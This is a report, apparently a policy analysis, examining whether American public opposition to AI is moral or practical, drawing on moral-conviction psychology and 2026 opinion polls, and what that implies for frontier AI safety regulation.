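# How moralized public opposition to AI would shape safety governance

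## What makes an attitude a moral one?

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from dislike of a single product to demands that companies stop building the technology. Some opponents expect bad results, such as lost jobs or dangerous mistakes. Others think that AI, or some use of it, is wrong regardless of the results. Psychologists developed ways to distinguish these two views on older issues, such as abortion and genetically modified food, and have recently applied them to AI. The distinction matters for law because the legislators who write rules for AI, including rules meant to prevent catastrophes, answer to voters of both kinds.

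Suppose Ruth and Daniel both oppose AI therapists, chatbots that counsel people in distress without a human clinician present. Ruth thinks the chatbots give poor advice and miss signs of danger. She would change her mind if good clinical trials showed that patients recovered as well with a chatbot as with a person. No trial would change Daniel's mind, because he thinks we owe a suffering person the attention of another human being, and that handing the task to a machine is wrong even if the patient gets better. Their answers to a poll question about whether they support AI therapists would be the same.

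Ruth's opposition is practical and would fade if the technology proved safe, useful or fairly shared. Daniel's is absolute, or what researchers also call consequence-insensitive. He would prohibit the practice however great its benefits and however small its risks. Either kind of opposition may or may not reflect a moral attitude, depending on how the person experiences it.

### Preference, convention and moral imperative

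*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), a research review, divides attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. A preference is a matter of taste. Someone who simply prefers a human therapist to a chatbot will usually not mind if a neighbor prefers the chatbot.

A convention is a norm that a group or an authority upholds, and it applies only within that group or jurisdiction. Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but acceptable in Britain, because it is wrong only when it breaks a local coordination rule. An objection to AI therapists based on convention might be that counselors need a license and chatbots have none. If the licensing board changed its rules, the objection would no longer apply.

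People experience a moral imperative as closer to a fact, true in every country and regardless of the law. If Daniel holds his view this way and the licensing board approved AI therapy, he would conclude that the board had made a mistake. Skitka and colleagues add that such attitudes are strongly tied to emotion, resist change, carry a sense of duty, and affect compromise and activism. The line between the conventional and the moral is not perfectly sharp, but children just over three can already tell the two apart reliably.

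The division between moral and nonmoral applies to a person's attitude, not to a topic. Abortion is the standard example of a moral issue, yet 31% of Americans say it is not one. Some people want access to abortion in case of an unwanted pregnancy, which is a preference. Others follow the doctrine of their religious community, and others see a fundamental question of right and wrong. Researchers have sometimes assumed which issues are moral. One analysis of the 2004 US presidential election counted abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war and the economy as nonmoral, without asking voters how they saw any of them.

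The only way to find out whether someone's attitude toward a use of AI is a moral one is to ask them, because it is easy to misjudge from the topic. An illustrator whose client has replaced her with an image generator may feel that the client wronged her, although job losses look like a practical matter. A father may regard his son's chatbot companion as just a waste of time, even if AI companions seem like a moral issue.

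### Measuring moral conviction

Moral conviction is a person's sense that their attitude on an issue rests on their core beliefs about right and wrong. It varies in degree, and the degree helps predict behavior, such as how much distance people keep from those who disagree, beyond what researchers can predict by having people sort their attitudes into moral and nonmoral, as some have done.

In the standard survey, researchers name an issue and ask people directly how much their feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions". Later versions add a question on whether those feelings rest on "fundamental questions of right and wrong", and sometimes one on moral principles. People answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". An older set of questions uses a nine-point scale and is about the person's position instead of their feelings. People rate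 how far their position is "a moral stance", how far it is "morally correct" and how far it reflects strong personal principles.

All of this relies on self-report. Skitka and colleagues concede that people can't always explain well why an attitude is moral for them, but argue that they have little trouble recognizing whether it is, and to what degree. That seems a fair defense, since the aim is to measure how the person sees the matter. But the scores still depend on what people take "moral" to mean, and someone who uses the word for emphasis will score high.

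Moral conviction is different from strength of feeling, though the two are easy to confuse. Psychologists use "attitude strength" for properties such as how important an issue is to a person, how certain she is of her view and how central the view is to her. A freelance translator may be completely certain in her opposition to AI translation, and care about no political issue more, because it threatens half her income. But if she sees the competition as bad luck rather than a wrong, her moral conviction is low. Her brother may object on moral grounds to sending a condolence letter written by a chatbot, but soon forget about the issue.

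Evidence supports the distinction outside such made-up cases. People with stronger moral conviction show more physical arousal, measured by skin conductance, even after controlling for how important and extreme their attitudes are. In some data, measures of attitude strength and moral conviction relate to other variables in opposite directions. Skitka and colleagues therefore excluded from their review studies that used importance as a stand-in for moral conviction, as well as studies that averaged people's convictions across many issues.

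Other psychologists distinguish less sharply between moral attitudes and other strong attitudes. Luttrell and Togans (2021) treat an attitude's moral basis as one predictor of its strength among several. Their longitudinal studies, taken together, linked moral basis to stability over time, though the link seemed to vary by topic. The two views are compatible, because a moral basis may be one of several things that make an attitude strong, and self-interest or expert knowledge can make an attitude just as strong without it. On either view, a poll in which most people say they are "very concerned" about AI does not show how many of them see it as a question of right and wrong.

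If moral convictions feel like facts that hold everywhere, people with more moral conviction should also say that their position is objectively true and applies in all cultures. Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis of three studies that tested this on 21 issues, including gun control, immigration and capital punishment. Moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with perceived objectivity and at 0.44 with perceived universality, and it predicted both across issues after controls for attitude strength. Squaring these correlations shows that moral conviction shared about a quarter of its variation with perceived objectivity and about a fifth with perceived universality.

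These relationships are substantial by the standards of survey psychology, but many people could still feel strongly that an issue is moral and accept that another society might reasonably see it differently. Experiments support the survey findings. People decide faster whether everyone should or should not do something after judging it morally right or wrong than after judging it pragmatically good or bad, or pleasant or unpleasant.

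### Absolute opposition

Researchers studying new technologies have relied heavily on a different measure, taken from work on "protected values", which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Many people believe, for instance, that the law should forbid the sale of human organs even if an organ market would leave people better off on average. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, applied the measure to the genetic engineering of plants and animals.

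The researchers asked a sample of Americans to accept or reject four statements about genetic engineering. One was "I do not oppose this." The key statement was that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits" and however minor the risks. The other two were that allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everybody thought otherwise. The researchers classed opponents as absolute if they accepted the key statement and nonabsolute if they rejected it. They set aside 56 people who said they did not oppose genetic engineering but also accepted the key statement.

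Of the 803 people who remained, 515 opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of those, or 46% of everyone classified, opposed it absolutely. The choice of statement made little difference, since 80% of participants gave the same answer to the last three. Scott and colleagues put the same statements to the same people about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% were absolute opponents. Large shares of absolute opposition are therefore not unique to new technology. People readily give absolute answers about practices they find repugnant, some of which plainly do harm.

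Absolute opposition and moral conviction often go together, but a person can have moral conviction without being absolutely opposed. Suppose Ruth objects to AI therapists because she thinks companies are risking the lives of desperate people. She may see this as a matter of right and wrong and give the highest answer on every moral conviction question. She would still reject the statement that AI therapists should be illegal whatever their benefits, because her moral objection is to the harm. Her opposition is also practical, since it would end if the harm did.

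Moral views fairly often begin with a perception of harm. In three longitudinal studies that Skitka and colleagues describe, people took a psychology course that stressed animal welfare or watched videos of animals suffering in meat production. Many of them came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, and a stronger recognition of harm was part of the process. It is less certain whether such a conviction would lapse once the harm ended, since people can keep a conclusion after they have lost the reason for it.

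The measures can also disagree in the other direction. The key statement in the protected-values measure contains no moral words. A person might accept it because he cannot imagine a chatbot that helps patients much, and so answers about the chatbots he knows instead of the ideal one he was told to suppose. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin write only that moral opponents often "profess" to be insensitive to consequences, which leaves open whether they really are. Gray and Schein (2016) go further in *No Absolutism Here* and deny that the American food survey contains any evidence of real absolutism.

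A person can be absolutely opposed to a practice and also believe that it is harmful. Daniel may well think that AI therapists hurt patients, but he is an absolute opponent because no amount of benefit would make him accept them. This difference matters a lot to a regulator, because evidence that a product is safe is relevant to Ruth's objection, however angry she is, but not to Daniel's.

### Moralized people and moralized debates

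Moralization is the process by which an attitude gains moral conviction; demoralization is the reverse. Definitions differ on where the process starts. The psychologist Paul Rozin's 1999 definition, quoted in Real Good Center's *Moralization* (2021), applies to things that were morally neutral and then took on a moral quality. *The what, how, and why of moralization* (Rhee, Schein and Bastian, 2019) counts any move from lesser to greater moral significance. The broader definition suits AI better because it also covers people who always had faint moral doubts about the technology and then came to hold them firmly.

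Moralization can happen in one person or across a society. Most Americans in the mid-twentieth century saw smoking as a matter of taste, but it has become steadily more moralized since. Abortion was once unrestricted by American law, and providers advertised openly. The first restrictions had more to do with medical licensing, and doctors' wish to be rid of competition from midwives and homeopaths, than with morality.

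A society can moralize an issue in its public debate without most of its members doing so in private, so each needs separate evidence. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that reports four studies, provides both. One study found that American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 contained moral language at levels comparable to headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. To measure individual attitudes, representative samples of Americans were asked about particular uses of AI, with questions based on the same ideas as the food survey: whether benefits would change their view, whether the amount matters, and whether the practice would be wrong everywhere.

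The headline study is good evidence of what newspapers print, but not of how many readers share the sentiment. A handful of campaigners, clergy and columnists can fill the news with moral language while most readers regard AI as a convenience or a nuisance. A conviction can also be so widely shared in a town or a profession that no one thinks to write about it. A legislator who judges her constituents by the press could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many of them hold moral convictions about AI.

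### Safety rules

Ruth and Daniel object to one product, whereas safety rules are meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such harms include an epidemic that someone engineers using a model, and a model that acts against its developers' wishes and that they can no longer shut down.

A legislature can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, report serious incidents to a government agency, and protect the model from theft, since a thief could run a copy without safeguards. It can go further by requiring a license to train a very large model, or by ordering a pause in training altogether.

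Many other AI rules address harms other than catastrophe. Labor rules protect people whose employers want to replace them or monitor them with software. Copyright rules determine whether developers may train models on books and pictures without paying for them. Rules for children limit what a chatbot may discuss with a minor. Data-center rules cover electricity, water, noise and land. In each case, somebody can already point to an injury, such as a lost commission or a higher electricity bill. The worst harms that safety rules address have not happened, so the case for them rests on forecasts, laboratory tests and smaller incidents that may or may not be warnings of larger ones.

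The two groups of rules sometimes overlap in their effects. A county that refuses a data center to protect its water supply also denies developers some computing power, but the refusal doesn't require anyone to test a model. A ban on AI therapists would satisfy Daniel completely and Ruth for now. The company that built the underlying model could still train a more powerful one with no new duty to test it or keep it secure.

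## How widespread is opposition to AI, and how much do voters care?

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, and most want more regulation of it, but few consider it one of their most important issues. Discussions of public opposition to AI often conflate four things: dislike of the technology, worry about its effects, support for regulation, and salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or name the country's problems. For example, a programmer may love her coding assistant and still want the government to test the model behind it, while someone who detests chatbots may never consider them when voting.

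### Dislike

In a March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters, 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones (Smith, 2026, *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*). Of the topics in the survey, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular. Most respondents (57%) thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared 2026 surveys by five other pollsters: Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. All five used random samples rather than internet volunteers, and all found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The size of the gap varied widely, depending heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer.

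Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or more good, but only Gallup offered a middle answer. In Gallup's May survey of 3,270 adults, conducted with Bentley University, only 9% said AI does more good. Nearly four in ten said it does more harm, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In Quinnipiac's March survey of 1,397 adults, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. Removing the middle answer seems to add about 25 points to the favorable side and about 15 to the unfavorable side, so many people in the middle may lean toward AI when pressed.

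Part of that difference may arise because Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives. People are less pessimistic about their own future with AI than about society's. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 40% of adults expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively. For AI's effect on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

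People with strong feelings about AI are mostly hostile to it. In the Ipsos survey of October 2026, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". According to Gallup (2026), attitudes improved for two years after 2023, then worsened in 2026, when the share of people who see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to nearly 40%.

### Worry

Pew has the longest series on worry about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming popular, and was still 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

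The total held steady, but concern changed considerably within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The question also measures only the balance between concern and excitement. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times, so worry could have deepened without changing the total.

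Worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown. In 2024, 64% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By 2026, 71% said so. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Polls on AI and human extinction give such different figures that they can seem contradictory. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a poll covered that month by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, only 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of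 AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

These answers are compatible. A person can be somewhat concerned about a catastrophe she thinks has a one-in-fifty chance of happening, as most people would be about a plane with those odds of crashing. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who expect disaster.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Safety rules address both dangers, but a campaign focused only on AI escaping human control would not address the more common concern.

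### Support for regulation

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and this result depends less on how the question is worded. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. When Pew asked a similar question in February with a "not sure" option, 16% chose that option, but 63% still said too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), the figure was 71%.

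People can want slower AI development without wanting a law. Quinnipiac's September poll has the most useful question about laws because it mentions a tradeoff. It asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 86% said yes and 9% said no. That burden falls on the companies, though, and support might be lower if the question mentioned higher prices or a delayed medical tool. Quinnipiac also found that 91% consider "guardrails" important, but this is weaker evidence of support for a law because the term doesn't refer to any particular rule.

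People who like AI often want it regulated too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% agreed, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

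Support for regulation was already high and has risen slightly. The share who say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). But in a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters said they lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Many voters therefore want more regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well.

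The AP-NORC poll also asked about the government's priorities, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said so about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show whether they would choose a safety law or a labor law if Congress had time for only one.

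### Salience

In The Argument's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. They made up more than 90% of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which may be too harsh. A voter who can list only two issues may still care a good deal about a third. Some people also express their worry about AI as worry about another issue. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Someone with that fear might well tell a pollster that his top issue is jobs. Other voters may think extinction is likely but that politicians can't do anything about it. Theusch, speaking of AI in general, says he has no way to control it.

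The 6% is a single reading from early summer, so it can't show whether salience has risen since 2023. It also predates the warnings about rogue AI agents that Quinnipiac cited as background to its September poll. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races by October. That suggests AI is becoming more important in elections, at least where it involves local data centers and electricity bills. But a candidate can win votes by opposing a data center without having any position on testing models.

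When salience is low, a legislator runs little risk in voting against a safety rule that 86% of the public supports, because hardly anyone will remember the vote on election day. The companies that the rule would bind will remember it. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

### Party, age and sex

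Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats when Pew began its series in 2021. By June 2025 the parties were equally worried, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and a year later Democrats were more worried. The gap was widest in September 2026, in the AP-NORC poll and in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

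| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Pew, June 2026, in Roser | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

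The questions differ, so the rows do not form a trend. Only the two Pew rows share the same wording, and there the gap grew from 1 point to 7. The gaps may have been wider in September because President Trump had come out against slowing AI development. Republicans asked about the pace of AI may now be answering partly about him. Even so, 54% of Republicans disagreed with him on the pace.

The parties agree on more than the table suggests. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be priorities. Democrats were more concerned about environmental harm, and Republicans about competition with China. If these differences grow into a lasting division, they could affect the quality of any safety law, as the report discusses later.

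Age differences depend on the question. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, a larger share than among all adults. In Pew's series, the share who are concerned is highest among people 65 and older, at 59%, with those under 30 close behind. On the pace of AI, Fox News and YouGov found older people more likely to say it is moving too fast, while Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Fox News also found women more likely than men to say that AI is moving too fast.

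### Other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup surveyed 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Western countries were among the more worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Ipsos found a similar regional pattern in its 2026 survey of 32 countries, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The United States ranks near the top for pessimism in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*.

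People can be optimistic about AI in general and still pessimistic about its effect on work. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The international figures matter for safety rules because several of the leading developers are based in the United States. American voters have more direct influence over those companies than voters elsewhere, and they are also among the more hostile to AI.

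### Why people use what they distrust

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them live in countries where most feelings about it are positive. This only partly explains how widespread use can coexist with opposition. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear AI more, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

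Americans' use of AI is growing quickly. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). By November, then, 62% used it at least occasionally. Since about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, at least one in ten must be concerned and still use it, and the real share is probably much higher.

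Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and tests but is deeply concerned about what it does to children. If she gave it up, she would have more work and her students would be just as exposed to it. People benefit from their own use of AI, while much of the harm they fear comes from other people's use. That is a good reason to want a law, since it would bind other people too.

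People may also trust a tool enough to use it without trusting the company that makes it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in Gallup's poll, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Much of the worry is also about future jobs and future systems, and people who fear those can still find today's chatbots useful.

Some users doubt that AI is good even for them. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. Use is therefore weak evidence of approval. It may still limit which policies people will support, because a ban would take away a tool they use regularly, while a rule requiring developers to test their models first would affect them little.

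### What the polls leave out

These pollsters seldom ask people whether their view of AI is a moral one or whether proof of safety would change it, so Ruth and Daniel could give Pew and AP-NORC identical answers.

Even the most restrictive poll options don't separate people who want a pause from people who oppose powerful AI outright. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47% said slow down and 30% said stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Because Quinnipiac's stop option is conditional, some of the 30% may want only a pause, while others may oppose powerful AI whatever an evaluation showed and have chosen the closest answer available.

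High and steady opposition alone therefore doesn't show whether AI has become a moral issue for most of its opponents. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026, but the 2023 group could have disliked it mainly as a threat to their jobs, while the 2026 group could see it as morally wrong. A few recent studies have asked about morality directly.

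## Is opposition to AI moral or practical?

Many Americans who oppose a particular use of AI say no benefit would change their minds. But they are a minority of the public, and much of the resistance to AI at work fades when people imagine AI that does the job better and more cheaply. This evidence comes from surveys about uses of AI, such as art, therapy and weapons, and none of them measured how many people think it is wrong to build frontier AI.

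### Absolute opposition to particular uses

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. Its study of 69,890 headlines found about as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food. It also found that moral language about AI surged after companies launched ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Journalists seem to use more moral language when readers can try a new product themselves. But moral language can also favor AI, as it would in a headline accusing a school of cheating its pupils by banning chatbots.

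The surveys are better evidence of what the public thinks. Across three of them, between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed a given use of AI, and most of these opponents opposed it absolutely. In an early version of the preprint, which had only two studies, most opponents were absolute about AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but not about the fourth use it covered.

For the use that 44% of the public opposed, most opponents were absolute, so more than 22% and at most 44% of the public opposed it absolutely. In the 2016 American survey on genetically engineered food, 71% of opponents were absolute. If the same were true of this use of AI, 31% of the public would oppose it absolutely.

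| | Share opposed | Absolute, if half of opponents are | Absolute, if 71% are, as with GM food | Absolute, if all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least opposed use of AI | 6% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Most opposed use of AI | 44% | 22% | 31% | 44% |

We can't add up the shares for different uses, because the same people may oppose several. But anyone who absolutely opposes every use must also absolutely oppose the least opposed one, so such people make up at most about 6% of the public. Even the highest possible figure for a single use, 44%, is slightly below the 46% who absolutely opposed genetically engineered food. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, stresses in his introduction to the latter's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that the people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

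A poll on self-driving cars gives a rough check on the top of the range. *Please let the robots have this one*, an article in The Argument, reports a September 2025 poll in which 41% of respondents wanted their city or town to ban the cars and 28% wanted to allow them. Some of the 41% may think it wrong for a machine to drive people, while others may believe that the cars crash a lot. According to the article, other drivers caused most of the serious crashes involving Waymo's self-driving taxis, but a voter who hasn't heard this could want a ban for wholly practical reasons.

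### One attitude behind many answers

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues also tested whether people moralize each use of AI separately or AI in general. They used structural equation models, which can show whether a few hidden variables account for the correlations among many answers. A model with a single hidden variable, or "latent factor", fit best. So someone who thinks AI art is morally wrong is also more likely than average to think the same of legal AI, even though the two have little in common.

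A single general attitude toward AI is compatible with 6% of people opposing one use and 44% opposing another. For comparison, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in French, so a single factor can explain much of the pattern in their marks, even if nearly all pupils pass French and half fail algebra.

The model also can't show where the general attitude comes from. People might judge all uses of AI alike because they distrust the companies that make it, or because they dislike new technology. Some respondents tend to agree with any strongly worded statement, which would make their answers correlate whatever the topic.

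The early version of the preprint went further and took the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and people find reasons for them later. In the four-study version, the researchers add that moralizers typically justified their opposition in practical terms. That fits either order, and correlations among survey answers can't show whether the moral attitude or the practical reason came first. A person with a gut feeling against AI art may cite its water use because that reason sounds more respectable. Someone else may begin with a worry about harm, come to see the harm as a wrong, and then accurately give it as their reason when a researcher asks.

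A reader's prior views about AI can affect which explanation seems more natural. Inzlicht, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), calls AI "normal technology". A reader who agrees may suspect that the fiercest critics are rationalizing, while a reader who expects catastrophe may find their alarm reasonable.

### Giving up a benefit

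People don't always act on their survey answers, so the researchers also tested whether moralization predicts behavior. They invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

This is good evidence that people meant their survey answers, because those with high scores gave up something they could have had. The long gap also rules out that people reported moral objections to justify what they had just done in the task. The result is weaker evidence that morality caused the refusals. People who moralize AI may also believe that it makes mistakes, or have less practice with it, and either could deter them from using it for grading. People can also refuse to use a tool without wanting the law to forbid it, as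 many vegetarians do with meat.

### When AI does the job better

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, came closer to testing practical opposition directly. They asked Americans whether they would support automating an occupation with today's AI, and then with AI that outperformed human workers at a lower cost. If people oppose automation because AI does poor work, they should support it in the second case.

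The public supported automating 30% of 940 occupations at first, and 58% when told to assume that AI would outperform humans at lower cost. Another 12%, or about 113 occupations, stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. Friis and Riley measured repugnance on a seven-point scale of how far people see using AI in a job as inherently wrong, whatever its benefits. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. Moral discomfort with AI therapists therefore appears to be fairly common.

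These percentages are shares of occupations, not of people. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports 2,357 participants, who gave 23,570 ratings. Each person therefore rated about ten occupations, and each occupation got only about 25 ratings. That is too few to tell whether people find an AI priest more repugnant than an AI nanny, but the gap between priests and file clerks is much too large to be due to chance.

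For 42% of occupations, the public did not support automation even if AI were better and cheaper. If that group includes every occupation whose automation people found morally repugnant, about 30% of occupations remain where people resisted for some other reason. One likely reason is fear of losing jobs. A truck driver who fears for his livelihood has more cause to object if AI drives better than he does for less money. His opposition is practical because a guaranteed income might end it, though better technology would not.

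People may also object much more to AI replacing human workers than to AI itself. In Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, between 94% and 96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human workers. Many people who would be appalled by an AI priest might accept a parish using AI to draft its newsletter.

Public resistance to AI protects some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and have disproportionately White and female workforces. A law that followed the public's moral limits would therefore do little for low-paid workers such as file clerks.

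### The qualities people object to

Some objections to AI may rest on neither performance nor principle. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each participant considered 12 of them, marked whether each was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

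Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability, so practical considerations largely predict which uses people accept. But adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised the figure to 91.4%.

Not all of those 22 points represent absolute opposition. If people think a chatbot is dishonest because it poses as a human, labeling it as an AI could solve the problem. If they worry that nobody will answer for an AI's hiring decisions, a law could make the employer liable. The objection that a use of AI is unnatural is harder to resolve. Almost everyone who rated a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural, and it is hard to think of a regulation that would change that.

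Unnaturalness also mattered a lot. Among uses by organizations, one that everyone called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise similar use that nobody called unnatural. Among personal uses, benefit had the strongest effect. But people also tended to see unnatural uses as less beneficial (the correlation was -0.62 across the 100 items), so it is hard to tell how much of their objection would remain if they saw a benefit.

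The 91.4% refers to differences between the average ratings for each use, and those averages hide a lot of disagreement. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. Much of the rest came from differences between people, some of whom dislike nearly everything on the list.

Participants may also have ticked "unnatural" because they already disliked a use. Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove this effect by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted each use with those of people who rejected it. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before but still a considerable share.

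Opponents and supporters mostly agreed about which uses were risky and, to a lesser extent, which were unnatural. Their perceptions of benefit were only weakly correlated, at 0.20. This could mean that opponents would change their minds if they saw the benefits that supporters see, or that people who think a use is wrong are reluctant to admit that it helps anyone.

### What would change people's minds

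Another way to distinguish moral from practical opposition is to ask people for their reasons. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether each of five AI systems should be developed, drawn from a set of ten that included a lawyer, a telemarketer and a source of medical advice. For each system, participants completed one sentence explaining their answer and another describing what would reverse it. The researchers recruited for diversity of age and ethnicity, so their percentages don't represent any national public.

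About 38% of participants wanted someone to develop an AI elementary school teacher, the least popular of the ten systems, compared with 83% for an AI that provides IT support. Participants weighed costs and benefits in 91% of their answers about the IT worker, and appealed to a rule in 30% of their answers about the teacher, such as "a human touch is 100% necessary". Across all ten systems, people who appealed to a rule were more likely to oppose development.

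Yet hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind. Just over half of the answers mentioned how well the system works, 42% mentioned its effects on society, and 32% mentioned how people would use it. The paper reports that 0.02% would not switch, but that is less than one of roughly 985 answers, so the true figure is probably 2%.

That is far from the result in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which most opponents said that benefits would make no difference. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 2% includes supporters, who were explaining what would turn them against a system. But the form of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked opponents whether benefits would change their view, and a person who feels strongly can easily say no. Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence that ended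 in "if", which encourages them to name a condition even when they don't have one.

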